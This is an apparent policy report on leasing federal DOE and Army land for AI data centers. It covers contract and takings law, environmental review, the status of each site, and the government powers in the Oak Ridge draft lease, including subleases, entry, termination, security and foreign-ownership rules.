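A signed lease is a contract, and the government is generally bound by the same contract rules as anyone else. A new president cannot add a testing requirement to an existing lease by executive order. The agency can ask the tenant to accept the change, or use any right it reserved in the lease to change or end it. If the agency breaks the lease, the tenant can sue for damages in the Court of Federal Claims. The usual remedy is money rather than an order to keep the campus open, so the government can often stop honoring the lease if it is willing to pay.

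Congress can change the law after an agency signs a lease, but the government may then owe the tenant compensation. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina. Congress then passed a law that delayed a decision on their exploration plans. The leases required the companies to follow existing laws and certain future regulations, but not a new statute like this one. The Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money. A data center tenant would therefore look closely at any clause requiring it to obey future laws, since the wording could determine whether the government owes it compensation when the law changes.

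Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government does not owe damages as a contractor for the effects of its public and general acts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of government silk lost money because a federal restriction on rail freight delayed his shipment. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the restriction applied to shippers in general and was not aimed at his contract.

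*United States v. Winstar* (1996) showed the limits of that defense. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress restricted that treatment in 1989, and regulators seized some of the buyers for having too little capital. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. Congress was free to change the banking rules, but the government had agreed to bear the cost if a change broke its promise. The justices did not agree on their reasoning, so it is somewhat unclear how broadly the decision applies.

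These cases suggest that DOE's liability for stopping a training run depends on how the government stops it. If Congress banned all training runs above a certain size, on private and federal land alike, the ban would probably count as a public and general act. A lease that promised only land would not have guaranteed that large training runs would stay legal, so DOE would probably owe the tenant nothing for breach. If DOE instead closed one campus when the lease gave it no right to do so, it would probably owe damages, possibly including lost profits that the tenant could prove.

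A tenant might also claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, including leases. In *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973), the government condemned the rest of a grain company's lease on railroad land. The Supreme Court said the price had to reflect the remaining useful life of the company's buildings and the chance that the railroad would have renewed the lease. By the same reasoning, if the government seized an AI campus, it could have to pay for the data halls as well as a few years of land rent. But when the government is the landlord, courts usually treat the dispute as a contract matter.

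The government can avoid most of these costs by reserving specific rights before it signs a lease, because using such a right properly is not a breach. At Oak Ridge, for example, DOE proposed a right to end the lease if it could not otherwise control foreign influence. A right to pause training after a failed safety test could work the same way, if a tenant and its lenders accepted it.

### Environmental review before the lease takes effect

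The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) can delay a lease, and DOE can still withdraw with little loss during the review. NEPA requires DOE to complete an environmental study but not to choose the least harmful option. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on these studies and said that agencies need not examine the effects of separate projects. The ruling makes it harder for opponents to stop a data center in court.

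DOE first checks whether a categorical exclusion covers the project. If none does, it prepares either a shorter environmental assessment or a full impact statement, depending on how serious the effects are likely to be. Under the rules for Oak Ridge, the company can prepare the document itself or pay a contractor that DOE chooses and directs. A 2011 assessment already covers a range of industrial uses on one part of the site, so DOE may need to do little more there if a data center is among those uses.

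The Department of Energy (DOE) can sign the Oak Ridge lease before the review ends, provided the lease terminates if DOE then decides against the project. In the meantime, the company can apply for permits and design the buildings, but it generally cannot start construction or disturb the ground. It must ask DOE before taking any early step, and DOE's environmental compliance officer decides whether the step is allowed.

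Signing a lease before the environmental review is finished could turn the review into a formality. In a similar case, *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the Forest Service had issued oil and gas leases without a full impact statement. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the agency had to finish the statement first unless it kept the power to forbid all activity that would disturb the land. DOE's condition seems to meet that standard, provided DOE is willing to say no.

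The government would learn more from the NEPA review about a campus's electricity and water use than about its models. DOE could respond by requiring quieter cooling equipment or protection for a wetland. It could not use NEPA to demand a model evaluation, so it would have to negotiate for one in the lease before DOE's commitment became final.

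## Which federal sites have been offered, and what has become of each?

DOE can bargain over conditions only until it signs a lease, so what it can still ask for depends on how far each project has got. In July 2025 it picked four sites for AI data centers. By early December 2026 it had chosen developers for Savannah River and Paducah and had turned down the bidders at Oak Ridge. It does not appear to have chosen anyone for Idaho. Portsmouth, which was not among the four, is further along than any of them. The Army has also picked developers for two of its bases.

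### From sixteen sites to four

In April 2025 DOE asked industry how it might build data centers and power plants at sixteen DOE sites. According to a timeline from NNSA (2025), AI companies, data center developers, energy companies and members of the public responded. On July 24, the day after Trump issued his order on permits, Energy Secretary Chris Wright narrowed the list to Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah and the Savannah River Site.

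DOE held a separate competition for each site, so a company interested in several had to prepare a bid for each. The department's nuclear energy office opened the Idaho competition on September 8. On September 30, NNSA invited proposals for Savannah River, and the cleanup office and the Office of Science jointly invited proposals for Oak Ridge. The cleanup office opened the Paducah competition on November 4.

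At every site, the company would pay for the whole project, build and run it, arrange its connection to the grid, and take it down at the end. DOE said it would judge bids on whether the technology was ready, whether the finances were sound and how well the bidder had planned for permits. Unlike Biden's criteria, these did not include AI expertise, and the winners so far are companies that build or finance infrastructure.

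### Savannah River

NNSA offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres at Savannah River, a small part of the 310-square-mile site. On July 20, 2026, it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease (NNSA, 2026). Amentum would build a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, fueled by natural gas at first and nuclear power later.

NNSA stressed that it had not awarded a lease. The project still needs a successful negotiation, permits, and safety and security evaluations. Because the site handles nuclear materials, those evaluations will presumably concentrate on protecting the materials rather than the AI models at the data center. NNSA did not explain the phases of the lease. If Amentum is to receive the land in stages, NNSA may be able to negotiate again before each one, which would give it more leverage than negotiating only once.

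The announcement named no end user, cost or opening date. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) identifies DC BLOX, a digital infrastructure company, as a partner in Amentum's consortium. Neither company is an AI developer, so someone else will probably train or run the models. NNSA can require Amentum to pass conditions on to that customer before the customer signs anything. Amentum would have a reason to resist, since every condition could deter some of the customers it needs.

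Amentum also depends on the government for other work. For example, one of its companies is a subcontractor to the operator of Idaho National Laboratory. Amentum therefore has more to lose from a dispute with DOE than the rent and the building, which may give NNSA some influence over it that the lease does not provide. NNSA would not have this influence over an AI developer that did little business with DOE.

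Companies are also building on private land nearby. In *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, Van Brimmer (2026) counted twelve data center projects in the river basin, including an OpenAI campus near Savannah, a Google site outside Augusta and a Meta project in Aiken County, South Carolina. Together they would need an estimated 6,325 megawatts, about a sixth of it for the NNSA project. In early December Van Brimmer still described the Savannah River Site as a future home for data centers.

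The main local concern is water. Many of the new data centers recirculate their cooling water, but this takes more electricity, and the region's power plants draw heavily on the river. Academic experts told Van Brimmer that generating power for the twelve projects would consume at least 20 million gallons of water a day. Some of that power will come from plants elsewhere on the grid. NNSA's plan to generate electricity on-site would spare other customers the cost of new plants but would not necessarily reduce water demand.

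### Paducah

Paducah has the largest project of the original four sites. On July 29, 2026, DOE announced that it had selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra Energy to build and own the energy supply. The companies expect to spend more than $100 billion, all of it private money according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. DOE expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

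NextEra's plants will connect to the regional grid. The cooperative Big Rivers will supply the power wholesale to a local cooperative, Jackson Purchase, which will sell it to the campus. The Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, has to approve the power agreement. The federal government would own neither the power plants nor the data center. NextEra may also build some of its equipment near the DOE site rather than on it, and a ground lease would not apply to anything built off the site.

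Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky thanked Wright for securing "a long-term commitment from the federal government" to back the project. He did not say what the commitment was, and he may have meant only the lease. If DOE has promised to buy computing power or lend money, it would be a customer or lender as well as a landlord.

DOE expects the cleanup of the roughly 3,550-acre Paducah site to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Federal staff and contractors will therefore be working near the data halls for much of the campus's life, but being nearby will not give them a right to enter the halls or inspect the computers unless the lease provides one.

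Brookfield and NextEra did not have a finished lease when DOE announced the project. Four weeks later, a DOE spokesman still spoke of completing and signing the leases at Paducah and Portsmouth. By then DOE had publicly committed to Brookfield, so it could no longer use competing bids to negotiate better terms, but it could still refuse to sign.

### Oak Ridge and the American Energy Hubs

The competition at Oak Ridge ended without a winner. DOE had offered 95 acres beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory and 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park. More than half of the second tract lies within a national historical park on the site of K-25, a plant that enriched uranium for atomic bombs. In DOE's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, promoted the offer as a chance for companies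 to partner with the national laboratories.

Companies submitted proposals for Oak Ridge by the December 1 deadline, but DOE is turning them down for now. Ben Williams, the spokesman for DOE's cleanup office there, said in August 2026 that DOE would concentrate on the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah, and gave no other reason (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). He added that the department had not decided on future uses for Oak Ridge, so data centers remain possible.

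Size may have been a factor, since the two tracts total 245 acres, while the first two data center buildings at Portsmouth have about 1,300 acres of private land. Local opposition is a less convincing explanation. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but Pounds notes that they do not apply in the city, which has its own zoning rules.

Another possible reason is that DOE has other plans for Oak Ridge. In 2026 the cleanup office began promoting several of its sites as "American Energy Hubs", an initiative to reuse Manhattan Project and Cold War land for energy production, manufacturing and other industry. DOE counts the Paducah campus as part of the initiative and says the project follows the partnership model it used at Portsmouth. But a hub does not need a data center. The Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026)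 presents the Oak Ridge hub as a center for the nuclear industry, with companies that plan to enrich uranium, make reactor fuel and build small reactors.

The hubs also include land that the government no longer owns. DOE has transferred more than 2,500 acres at Oak Ridge to the community, and businesses there have announced about $10 billion of investment. A transfer is simpler than a lease for a company that wants to borrow against its land. But it ends the government's role as landlord, so DOE could impose conditions on a future data center there only through deed restrictions or a separate agreement.

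### Idaho

DOE offered about 44,000 acres at Idaho National Laboratory, far more than at any other site. It said it would give priority to data centers that came with new kinds of energy supply, such as advanced reactors or enhanced geothermal systems, which draw heat from rock by pumping water through it (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects at Idaho*, 2025). The first applications were due on November 7, 2025, and companies could keep applying after that.

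More than a year after that deadline, DOE does not appear to have announced a data center developer for Idaho. DOE accepts applications on a rolling basis, so it has not necessarily rejected anyone. The preference for new energy technology may have slowed the process. Paducah's developers chose gas and batteries, and even Amentum, which wants nuclear power at Savannah River, plans to begin with gas. DOE has also praised Paducah for its transmission capacity, water supply and fiber connections, which empty desert mostly lacks.

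DOE has been preparing the Idaho site for other private tenants. In January 2026 it changed its contract with Battelle Energy Alliance, the company that runs the laboratory, to require Battelle to support nuclear developers that hold a lease or similar agreement with DOE. Battelle must, where appropriate, have an agreement with each developer at the site on shared matters such as security. Under the contract, Battelle is not responsible for what a developer does on leased land. These terms concern nuclear projects, but if DOE used the same arrangement for a data center, the contractor running the site would have no general duty to supervise the tenant.

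Idaho and Tennessee have also been pursuing another DOE project, a "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus". On December 2, 2026, DOE selected Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee as hosts (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*). Idaho is still negotiating for its own campus (Mullenix, 2026, *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus*). The decision does not determine whether Idaho or Tennessee will get a data center on DOE land.

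### Military bases

The armed forces began offering land at about the same time as DOE. In 2025 the Air Force sought developers for land at Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia. It later added three installations in Alaska. In August 2026, 李 reported in *以土地换算力* ("Land for computing power") that most of the newer military projects had no contract yet.

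The Army has moved faster. It uses "enhanced use leases", which are long-term leases that let companies develop military land commercially. In March 2026 it conditionally selected two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. CyrusOne, a data center operator owned by funds of KKR and BlackRock, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The leases would run for 50 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

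The Army expects to receive a dedicated share of each data center's computing power in return for the lease, and plans to use it for AI weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). DOE has not announced such an arrangement at any of its four sites. The arrangement would let the government use the computers without buying time on them as an ordinary customer. Its value depends on the size of the share, which the Army has not made public. It would not give the Army access to the models that other customers run in the same building.

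These two data centers may be too small for frontier training. 李, citing the *Financial Times*, put the investment at about $2 billion each, which would pay for less than 40 megawatts at Paducah's cost per gigawatt. But the $2 billion may leave out the chips or cover only a first phase, and both tracts have room for much more capacity.

It is unclear whether the Army has signed a lease for the Fort Bliss land. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* reports that the Army has leased it to Carlyle, but in its March statement the Army described only negotiations. If the report is right, Fort Bliss may be the first of these projects on federal land to have a signed lease.

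On November 19, 2026, the Army offered land at nine more bases, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists them:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
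- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

These leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and proposals are due by January 18, 2027. The Army would prefer a power plant with a data center beside it and will consider a power plant alone, but it will reject a data center alone. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. The Army therefore seems to prioritize electricity over AI in this round.

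The Army had already sought data center developers for two of the nine sites, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, as Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) noted in March. The Army may be offering different land this time, or the earlier attempts may have failed to produce a deal.

The military is looking for tenants while public opposition to data centers grows. Cook cites an August survey in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. In the November elections, voters in ten states passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to In These Times. Restrictions on private land could make federal land more valuable to developers, and agencies could then ask for more in return. Critics object that military bases are hard for the public to enter, which makes projects there harder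 to contest.

Progress on Interior Department land is harder to trace. Trump's order did not require Interior to hold competitions, so a company could obtain land there without the public solicitations that make the DOE and Army projects traceable.

### How far each project has got

The table covers only the federal land at each site. A dash means that no agency has publicly reported that stage.

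| Site | Project | Announced | In negotiation | Signed | Under construction | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, for OpenAI; about 8 IT gigawatts | March 2026 | DOE lease unfinished in late August 2026 | — | — | First 800 megawatts in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield and NextEra; 1.8 gigawatts; over $100 billion; part of a 3,550-acre site | Land offered November 2025; project July 2026 | DOE lease unfinished in late August 2026 | — | — | Construction complete in 2031 |
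| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum; 1 gigawatt; 3,103 acres offered | Land offered September 2025 | Since July 2026 | — | — | No date given |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | No developer; 245 acres offered | Land offered September 2025 | None; DOE is turning down the proposals | — | — | None |
| Idaho National Laboratory | No announced developer; about 44,000 acres offered | Land offered September 2025 | — | — | — | None |
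| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle; 1,384 acres; about $2 billion | March 2026 | Since March 2026 | In These Times reports a lease; the Army's statement mentions only negotiations | — | Fiscal 2027, at least in part |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne; 1,201 acres; about $2 billion | March 2026 | Since March 2026 | — | — | Fiscal 2029 |
| Nine Army bases | No developers yet | November 2026 | — | — | — | None |
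| Eight Air Force and Space Force installations | No announced developers | 2025 and later | — | — | — | None |

### The 2027 deadline

DOE originally planned to have construction start by the end of 2025 and operation begin by the end of 2027, but that timetable has slipped by years. The department did not open the Paducah competition until November 2025, and bids were due on January 30, 2026, a month after the target for starting construction. DOE and NNSA then took about six months to choose Brookfield and more than seven to choose Amentum.

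Paducah will miss the 2027 target by about four years. It should be operating by 2032, according to Mullick (2026) in *Brookfield, NextEra plan $100 billion Kentucky AI data center campus*. Even Portsmouth will not have its first 800 megawatts until 2028. Of the projects with a published date, only Fort Bliss could meet the deadline, and the Army expects only minimal operation there by the end of fiscal 2027, in September of that year.

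The delay also makes the smaller campuses less certain to train frontier models. The Biden White House expected leading developers to want training sites of up to 5 gigawatts by about 2028. If they do, a campus with 1.8 gigawatts in 2031 may be too small for the largest training runs, unless a developer links it to others. It would still have enough power to run finished models for a very large number of customers.

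Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a later president will be in office when Paducah opens, and probably when most of Portsmouth does. That president will inherit any leases DOE signs now.

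## What powers does an Energy Department ground lease reserve to the government?

The Department of Energy (DOE) has not published a signed ground lease for any AI data center on its land. The closest substitute is its request for proposals at Oak Ridge, which set out the terms it expected a tenant to accept. Those terms would let DOE enter the land, require security measures, decide who could take over or sublet the site, and end the lease over foreign influence. They would not let it test a model or examine a training run.

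All these terms are drafts. DOE turned down the Oak Ridge bids, and the leases it has been negotiating at Paducah and Portsmouth may differ. In January 2026 the department paused all its solicitations for AI and energy projects on its land while it reviewed them, according to the official notice reproduced in BidPulsar's *Request for Proposals* (2026). It later chose developers for Paducah and Savannah River, but it does not appear to have announced what the review changed.

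The Oak Ridge request sets general requirements for any lease, and an appendix adds "possible mandatory clauses" that DOE might include, depending on the deal. DOE also posted a draft ground lease for the 95 acres beside the laboratory. *Request for Proposals*, a page on the federal contract tracking website Sweetspot, summarizes that draft and DOE's answers to bidders' questions. The lease would run for 20 to 30 years, with options to renew. DOE wanted to finish negotiating within 90 days of the bid deadline, starting from a nonbinding term sheet, so a strong bidder could have changed many of the details.

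### New tenants and lenders

The lessee cannot transfer the lease or sublet without DOE's written approval, which DOE can withhold for "any justifiable reason". This may be DOE's most useful power over an AI developer, because a developer that rents a data hall from the lessee is normally a subtenant. DOE could approve the sublease only if the developer signs a testing agreement with CAISI. The developer might object that model testing is not a justifiable reason to refuse a sublease, but DOE could cite the laboratory's national security mission.

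DOE does not seem to have planned to use its approval this way. It told bidders it would place no restrictions on future tenants except foreign entities, according to Sweetspot.

The approval clause also may not cover a customer that buys computing time, because such a customer is not necessarily a subtenant, even if it uses every chip in the building. The lessee could therefore run the data center itself and sell all its capacity to one AI developer under a service contract. Bidders had to tell DOE who would use the data center, for how long, and what they would do if a major customer left, but the general requirements do not give DOE a right to approve a new customer. DOE could close this gap by treating anyone who uses more than a set share of the chips as a subtenant.

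Lenders matter as much as tenants, because a company that borrows billions of dollars to build on leased land usually has to pledge the lease as collateral. If the company defaults, the lender can take over the project or sell it. Under the Oak Ridge terms, the lessee needs DOE's written approval before it pledges the lease, the project's income or a share of its ownership. It also needs approval to tie the project's debts to those of its other businesses, though DOE cannot unreasonably refuse that request.

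Through these approvals, DOE would learn who was financing the campus and could keep out a lender it distrusted. Lenders commonly ask a landlord to warn them before ending a lease and to give them time to fix the tenant's breach. DOE would probably have to accept both terms for a large campus to get financing.

### Entry and permitted uses

DOE's staff and agents can enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, for any purpose consistent with the tenant's permitted use. DOE does not have to reduce the rent for the disruption. The tenant must put up a fence or other boundary but cannot use it to keep DOE out in an emergency.

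The Department of Energy defined the property as the tracts of land, so the final lease would need to make clear whether DOE could also enter data halls that the lessee owned. An inspector inside a hall could check the locks, count the racks and identify the chips, which would give DOE a good estimate of the site's computing power. To learn what the chips were running, the inspector would need the operator's records or access to its software, which the entry clause does not provide.

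The tenant can use the land only for purposes the lease expressly permits. DOE also prohibits activities that endanger health and safety, harm the security of the site, or conflict with its environmental and operational limits. A tenant whose model broke into the laboratory's computer network would probably violate the security rule. Training a model that could help someone attack a distant power grid probably would not, because the rule protects the DOE site.

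DOE could go further by narrowing the permitted use. For example, the lease could allow only developers that have a testing agreement with CAISI to train models at the site. The Oak Ridge request described the purpose broadly, as an AI data center for training models, running finished ones, or both.

One possible mandatory clause protects DOE's own work. The tenant must not materially interfere with operations at Oak Ridge and must cooperate with reasonable changes if DOE adds a facility or program. DOE could use this clause to move a construction road, for example, but the clause would be a weak basis for changing which AI models a tenant trains.

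### Ending the lease early

The general requirements give DOE a right to terminate but leave most of the grounds to the final lease. The request names two grounds, a significant security risk and a significant risk of foreign influence, which apply only if the tenant cannot reduce the risk enough. According to Sweetspot, the draft lease also lets DOE terminate because of a national emergency or a change in the laboratory's mission.

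The emergency clause could be extremely broad, depending on how "emergency" is defined. The United States usually has dozens of declared national emergencies in force at once, many of which are the legal basis for sanctions on other countries. If any of them counted, DOE could end the lease at almost any time, and few banks would finance the campus. A tenant would probably insist on a narrower definition, such as an emergency in which DOE needs that particular land.

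The courts would decide whether DOE owed compensation for a disputed termination, based partly on how precisely the lease defined the grounds for termination. A precise definition would therefore help both DOE and the tenant.

### The security plan

Bidders had to propose a plan for dealing with cyber, physical, supply-chain and other security risks. DOE would then refine the plan with the winner, using existing standards and considering the tenant's activities and the site's needs. DOE would monitor security throughout the lease and could require further measures if it found a new risk.

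This is the easiest place in the draft to protect model weights, since stealing them is a cyber risk. For example, DOE could require the operator to limit who can copy them and tighten the rule as attackers improved. But the request does not mention weights or set a minimum standard, whereas Biden's order called for standards that covered them. DOE and the winner would have privately agreed on the level of protection after the selection.

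Security also counted for little in the competition. The security plan was one of seventeen parts of the project plan, and DOE ranked the project plan among the two least important of its five selection factors. The most important factors were the bidder's finances and what the bidder offered the government in return for the land.

The laboratory's security would not automatically cover a data center at Oak Ridge. The 95-acre site lies outside the laboratory's fence, and DOE told bidders that neither site had its own security protocols or access restrictions. The tenant would have to arrange much of its own security, as it would on private land.

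### What happens to the buildings

When the lease ends, the lessee must remove any buildings DOE tells it to, restore the land to its earlier condition and pay for the work. Before building, the lessee must survey the plants, wildlife, soil and water so that DOE can judge the restoration later. DOE expects the monitoring that follows to take more than five years in most cases.

The Department of Energy (DOE) can instead keep some or all of the buildings without paying for them. This right applies after an early termination as well as at the end of the term. Read literally, the lease would let DOE terminate in the fifth year and keep a nearly new data center for free. Lenders would be reluctant to accept that risk, so a tenant would try to change this clause too.

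Even then, DOE might not get a working data center. It can keep "structures or improvements", which would normally include the data halls, wiring and cooling systems (the building, second of the five layers). Tenants can usually take movable equipment with them, and that probably includes racks of chips. The AI developer could also copy the model weights elsewhere and erase the originals.

DOE requires a decommissioning bond, under which a third party pays for demolition if the lessee fails to do it. The rules for the 95-acre site are inconsistent about when the bond is due. One provision ties it to a point five years before the lease ends, while another requires a bond or payment before construction starts. If the lessee went bankrupt before posting a bond, DOE would have to pay for the demolition.

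The sites also differ on when the lessee must finish the removal. At the site beside the laboratory, the deadline is at least 24 months before the lease ends, so the lessee would lose two years of operation. At the other Oak Ridge site, the lessee has about 24 months after the lease ends. The Idaho solicitation also placed the removal period after the lease but left its length to negotiation, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025).

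### Paying rent in computing

Bidders at Oak Ridge had to propose what they would pay during development, construction and the first years of operation, and support the offer with local property prices. DOE would also consider payment in kind where the law allowed it, such as shared infrastructure or space for DOE equipment in the tenant's building. Bidders could also discuss providing computing power to DOE or its affiliated researchers.

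DOE wanted projects that could support Oak Ridge National Laboratory's needs in supercomputing, AI and quantum computing from as early as October 2028. But it did not require bidders to offer computing capacity or promise to buy any, and each project had to be viable without DOE's business. In Idaho, DOE expected rent mainly in cash but also allowed offers to pay in kind, as McDonald and colleagues note.

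Land rent alone would buy very little computing. Suppose the 95 acres are worth $50,000 an acre and the annual rent is 8 percent of their value, or $380,000. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, running one all year costs about $17,500, so the rent would pay for about 22 chips. Even if the land were worth ten times as much, the rent would pay for a little over 200 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. To get a useful amount of computing, DOE would have to persuade bidders to offer much more than the land is worth, or pay for the computing under a separate contract.

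Paying rent in computing could also disqualify the project from a federal loan. DOE's Loan Programs Office can lend up to 80 percent of an energy project's eligible costs for up to 30 years, and it encouraged bidders to apply. But Congress generally barred these loans for projects that receive certain other federal support or sell goods and services to a federal agency. A project on leased federal land can qualify if it pays the full market rent to the Treasury, entirely in cash.

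A tenant might avoid this conflict by keeping the power plant separate from the data center. DOE could then lend money for the power plant and accept computing as part of the payment for the data center's land. The loan office decides such cases individually and may exempt support for a part of the project that is fully separate from the loan. Without an exemption, DOE might have to choose between lending to the project and using its computers.

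### Who can own the tenant

DOE's strictest rules concern foreign ownership. A bidder at Oak Ridge had to be organized under US law, have a place of business in the United States, and have "majority domestic ownership and control". An American subsidiary of a foreign company would meet the first two conditions but normally fail the third. DOE said it would not review bids from foreign organizations and kept sole discretion to rule a bidder ineligible because of risk.

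DOE had already used nearly the same test for research and technology funding. Its funding guidance applied the test to organizations that received money directly or through another recipient, unless DOE granted a waiver (Department of Energy, 2025). The Oak Ridge ownership rule does not mention waivers.

A separate rule excludes any "entity of concern", which Congress defined in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The term includes companies on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, the Commerce Department's Entity List for export controls, or a list connected with human rights abuses against Uyghurs in China. The Secretary of Energy can add others that pose an unmanageable threat to national security or an unmanageable risk of intellectual property theft.

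The law that DOE cites restricts who can receive DOE money or work on certain programs. A ground lease may involve no DOE money, so DOE used the lease itself to extend the restriction. One possible mandatory clause bars entities of concern from participating in the project. Bidders also had to certify that none of their partners was an entity of concern.

DOE would keep checking for foreign connections because owners can change over a lease of 20 or 30 years. The bidder and each partner must disclose their foreign connections and correct the disclosure within 15 business days of learning that it is no longer accurate. The possible mandatory clauses would also require the lessee to notify DOE before certain dealings with a "foreign country of concern". In the CHIPS Act, that term covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any country the Secretary of State adds.

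The warnings cover new investors, loans, joint ventures and technology licenses, and the lessee must also report changes to its board. They also cover equipment, including internet-connected hardware from a country of concern and software written in one. The lessee must report if a company from such a country will have physical or remote access to equipment after delivery. Because a data center buys large amounts of networking and power equipment, these reports could give DOE detailed information about the supply chain, but none about the models.

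The Department of Energy (DOE) can review these risks throughout the lease and share its findings with other agencies. If it finds a problem, it can require changes, including the removal of a person or company from the project. It can terminate the lease if a significant risk remains, and the tenant cannot appeal the decision. A tenant might still sue for breach of contract, for example by arguing that DOE had acted in bad faith, but its case would be weak because it had agreed to this clause.

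### Brookfield and SoftBank

DOE's later choices raise the question of whether it applied the Oak Ridge majority-ownership rule at every site. Brookfield has Canadian roots, and SB Energy belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese group. Canada and Japan are US allies, but the rule has no exception for allies.

The Department of Energy (DOE) invited proposals from "U.S. companies" in the Paducah competition. It had used the same phrase in its Oak Ridge announcement, and the full Oak Ridge request added the ownership test. Paducah's bidders may therefore have faced the same test, but DOE has not mentioned one in its public statements about the deal.

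The Paducah lease will cover about 785 acres, according to the Department of Energy (DOE) announcement *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026). The Associated Press' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) identifies the developer as Brookfield Asset Management and describes its funding as private equity. The firm's largest shareholder is Brookfield Corporation, which is based in Toronto. But Brookfield could sign the lease through an American company that it manages and mostly American investors own. That company might have majority domestic ownership, though domestic control would be harder to argue. DOE has not explained which entity will sign or how it counted the owners.

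The Oak Ridge ownership rule fits Portsmouth even less well. An affiliate of SB Energy would apparently fail the test as long as SoftBank owned most of it, and Japan is also financing the gas plants at Portsmouth. DOE does not appear to have published an ownership rule for Portsmouth. The simplest explanation is that DOE either did not apply the Oak Ridge rule there or made an exception.

The Oak Ridge request cites a statute for the ban on entities of concern but not for the majority-ownership test. The test therefore seems to be Energy Department policy, which the department can change from one site to the next. This lets the department accept investment from allies, but a company cannot tell from the Oak Ridge draft what another site will require.

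Savannah River raises fewer questions because Amentum is an American company. DOE made the same basic demands of developers there as at Oak Ridge, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*.

### An example: a subtenant with a foreign investor

Suppose an American company leases the Oak Ridge land, builds a data center and wants to sublet it to an AI developer in California. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 15 percent of the developer, and Americans own the rest.

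The lessee first asks DOE to approve the sublease. The developer is majority American, so it passes the ownership test if DOE applies that test to subtenants. The fund is not a listed entity of concern, and its home country is not a country of concern. DOE can still ask what the fund gets for its money, such as a board seat, technical information or a right to use the models.

If the answers worry DOE, it can refuse the sublease or set conditions, such as requiring the developer to deny the fund any access to the data center or the weights. It could also ask for model testing at this point. DOE has considerable leverage because the lessee already has an expensive building and needs a tenant.

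Three years later, the fund raises its stake to 40 percent. The lessee must update its disclosure within 15 business days of learning about the change, so the sublease needs to require the developer to report new investors promptly. DOE reviews the risk again and tells the lessee that the fund must reduce its stake. DOE has no direct contract with the developer, so if the developer refuses, DOE's last resort is to terminate the ground lease, which would punish the lessee for the developer's decision. A careful lessee would therefore reserve the right to evict the developer if DOE objected to an investor.

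The result would depend on who the investor was:

| Investor in the AI developer | DOE's position under the Oak Ridge drafts |
|---|---|
| Canadian pension fund with 10 percent | The developer is still majority American, but DOE can review the investment and refuse the sublease |
| Japanese company with 60 percent | The developer fails the majority-ownership test if DOE applies it to subtenants |
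| Investment fund with 10 percent, led by someone with ties to China | The lessee must warn DOE in advance if the developer counts as a project partner; DOE can demand changes or refuse |
| Company on the Entity List with 10 percent | The company cannot participate in the project, and DOE would have to decide whether owning shares in a subtenant counts as participation |

If the developer bought computing time instead of subletting the building, DOE might have no sublease to refuse. The department could still review the developer's investors if the developer counted as a member of the project team, a term the request does not clearly define. A lease that applied the foreign-influence rules to every large customer would remove this uncertainty.

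### What the drafts leave out

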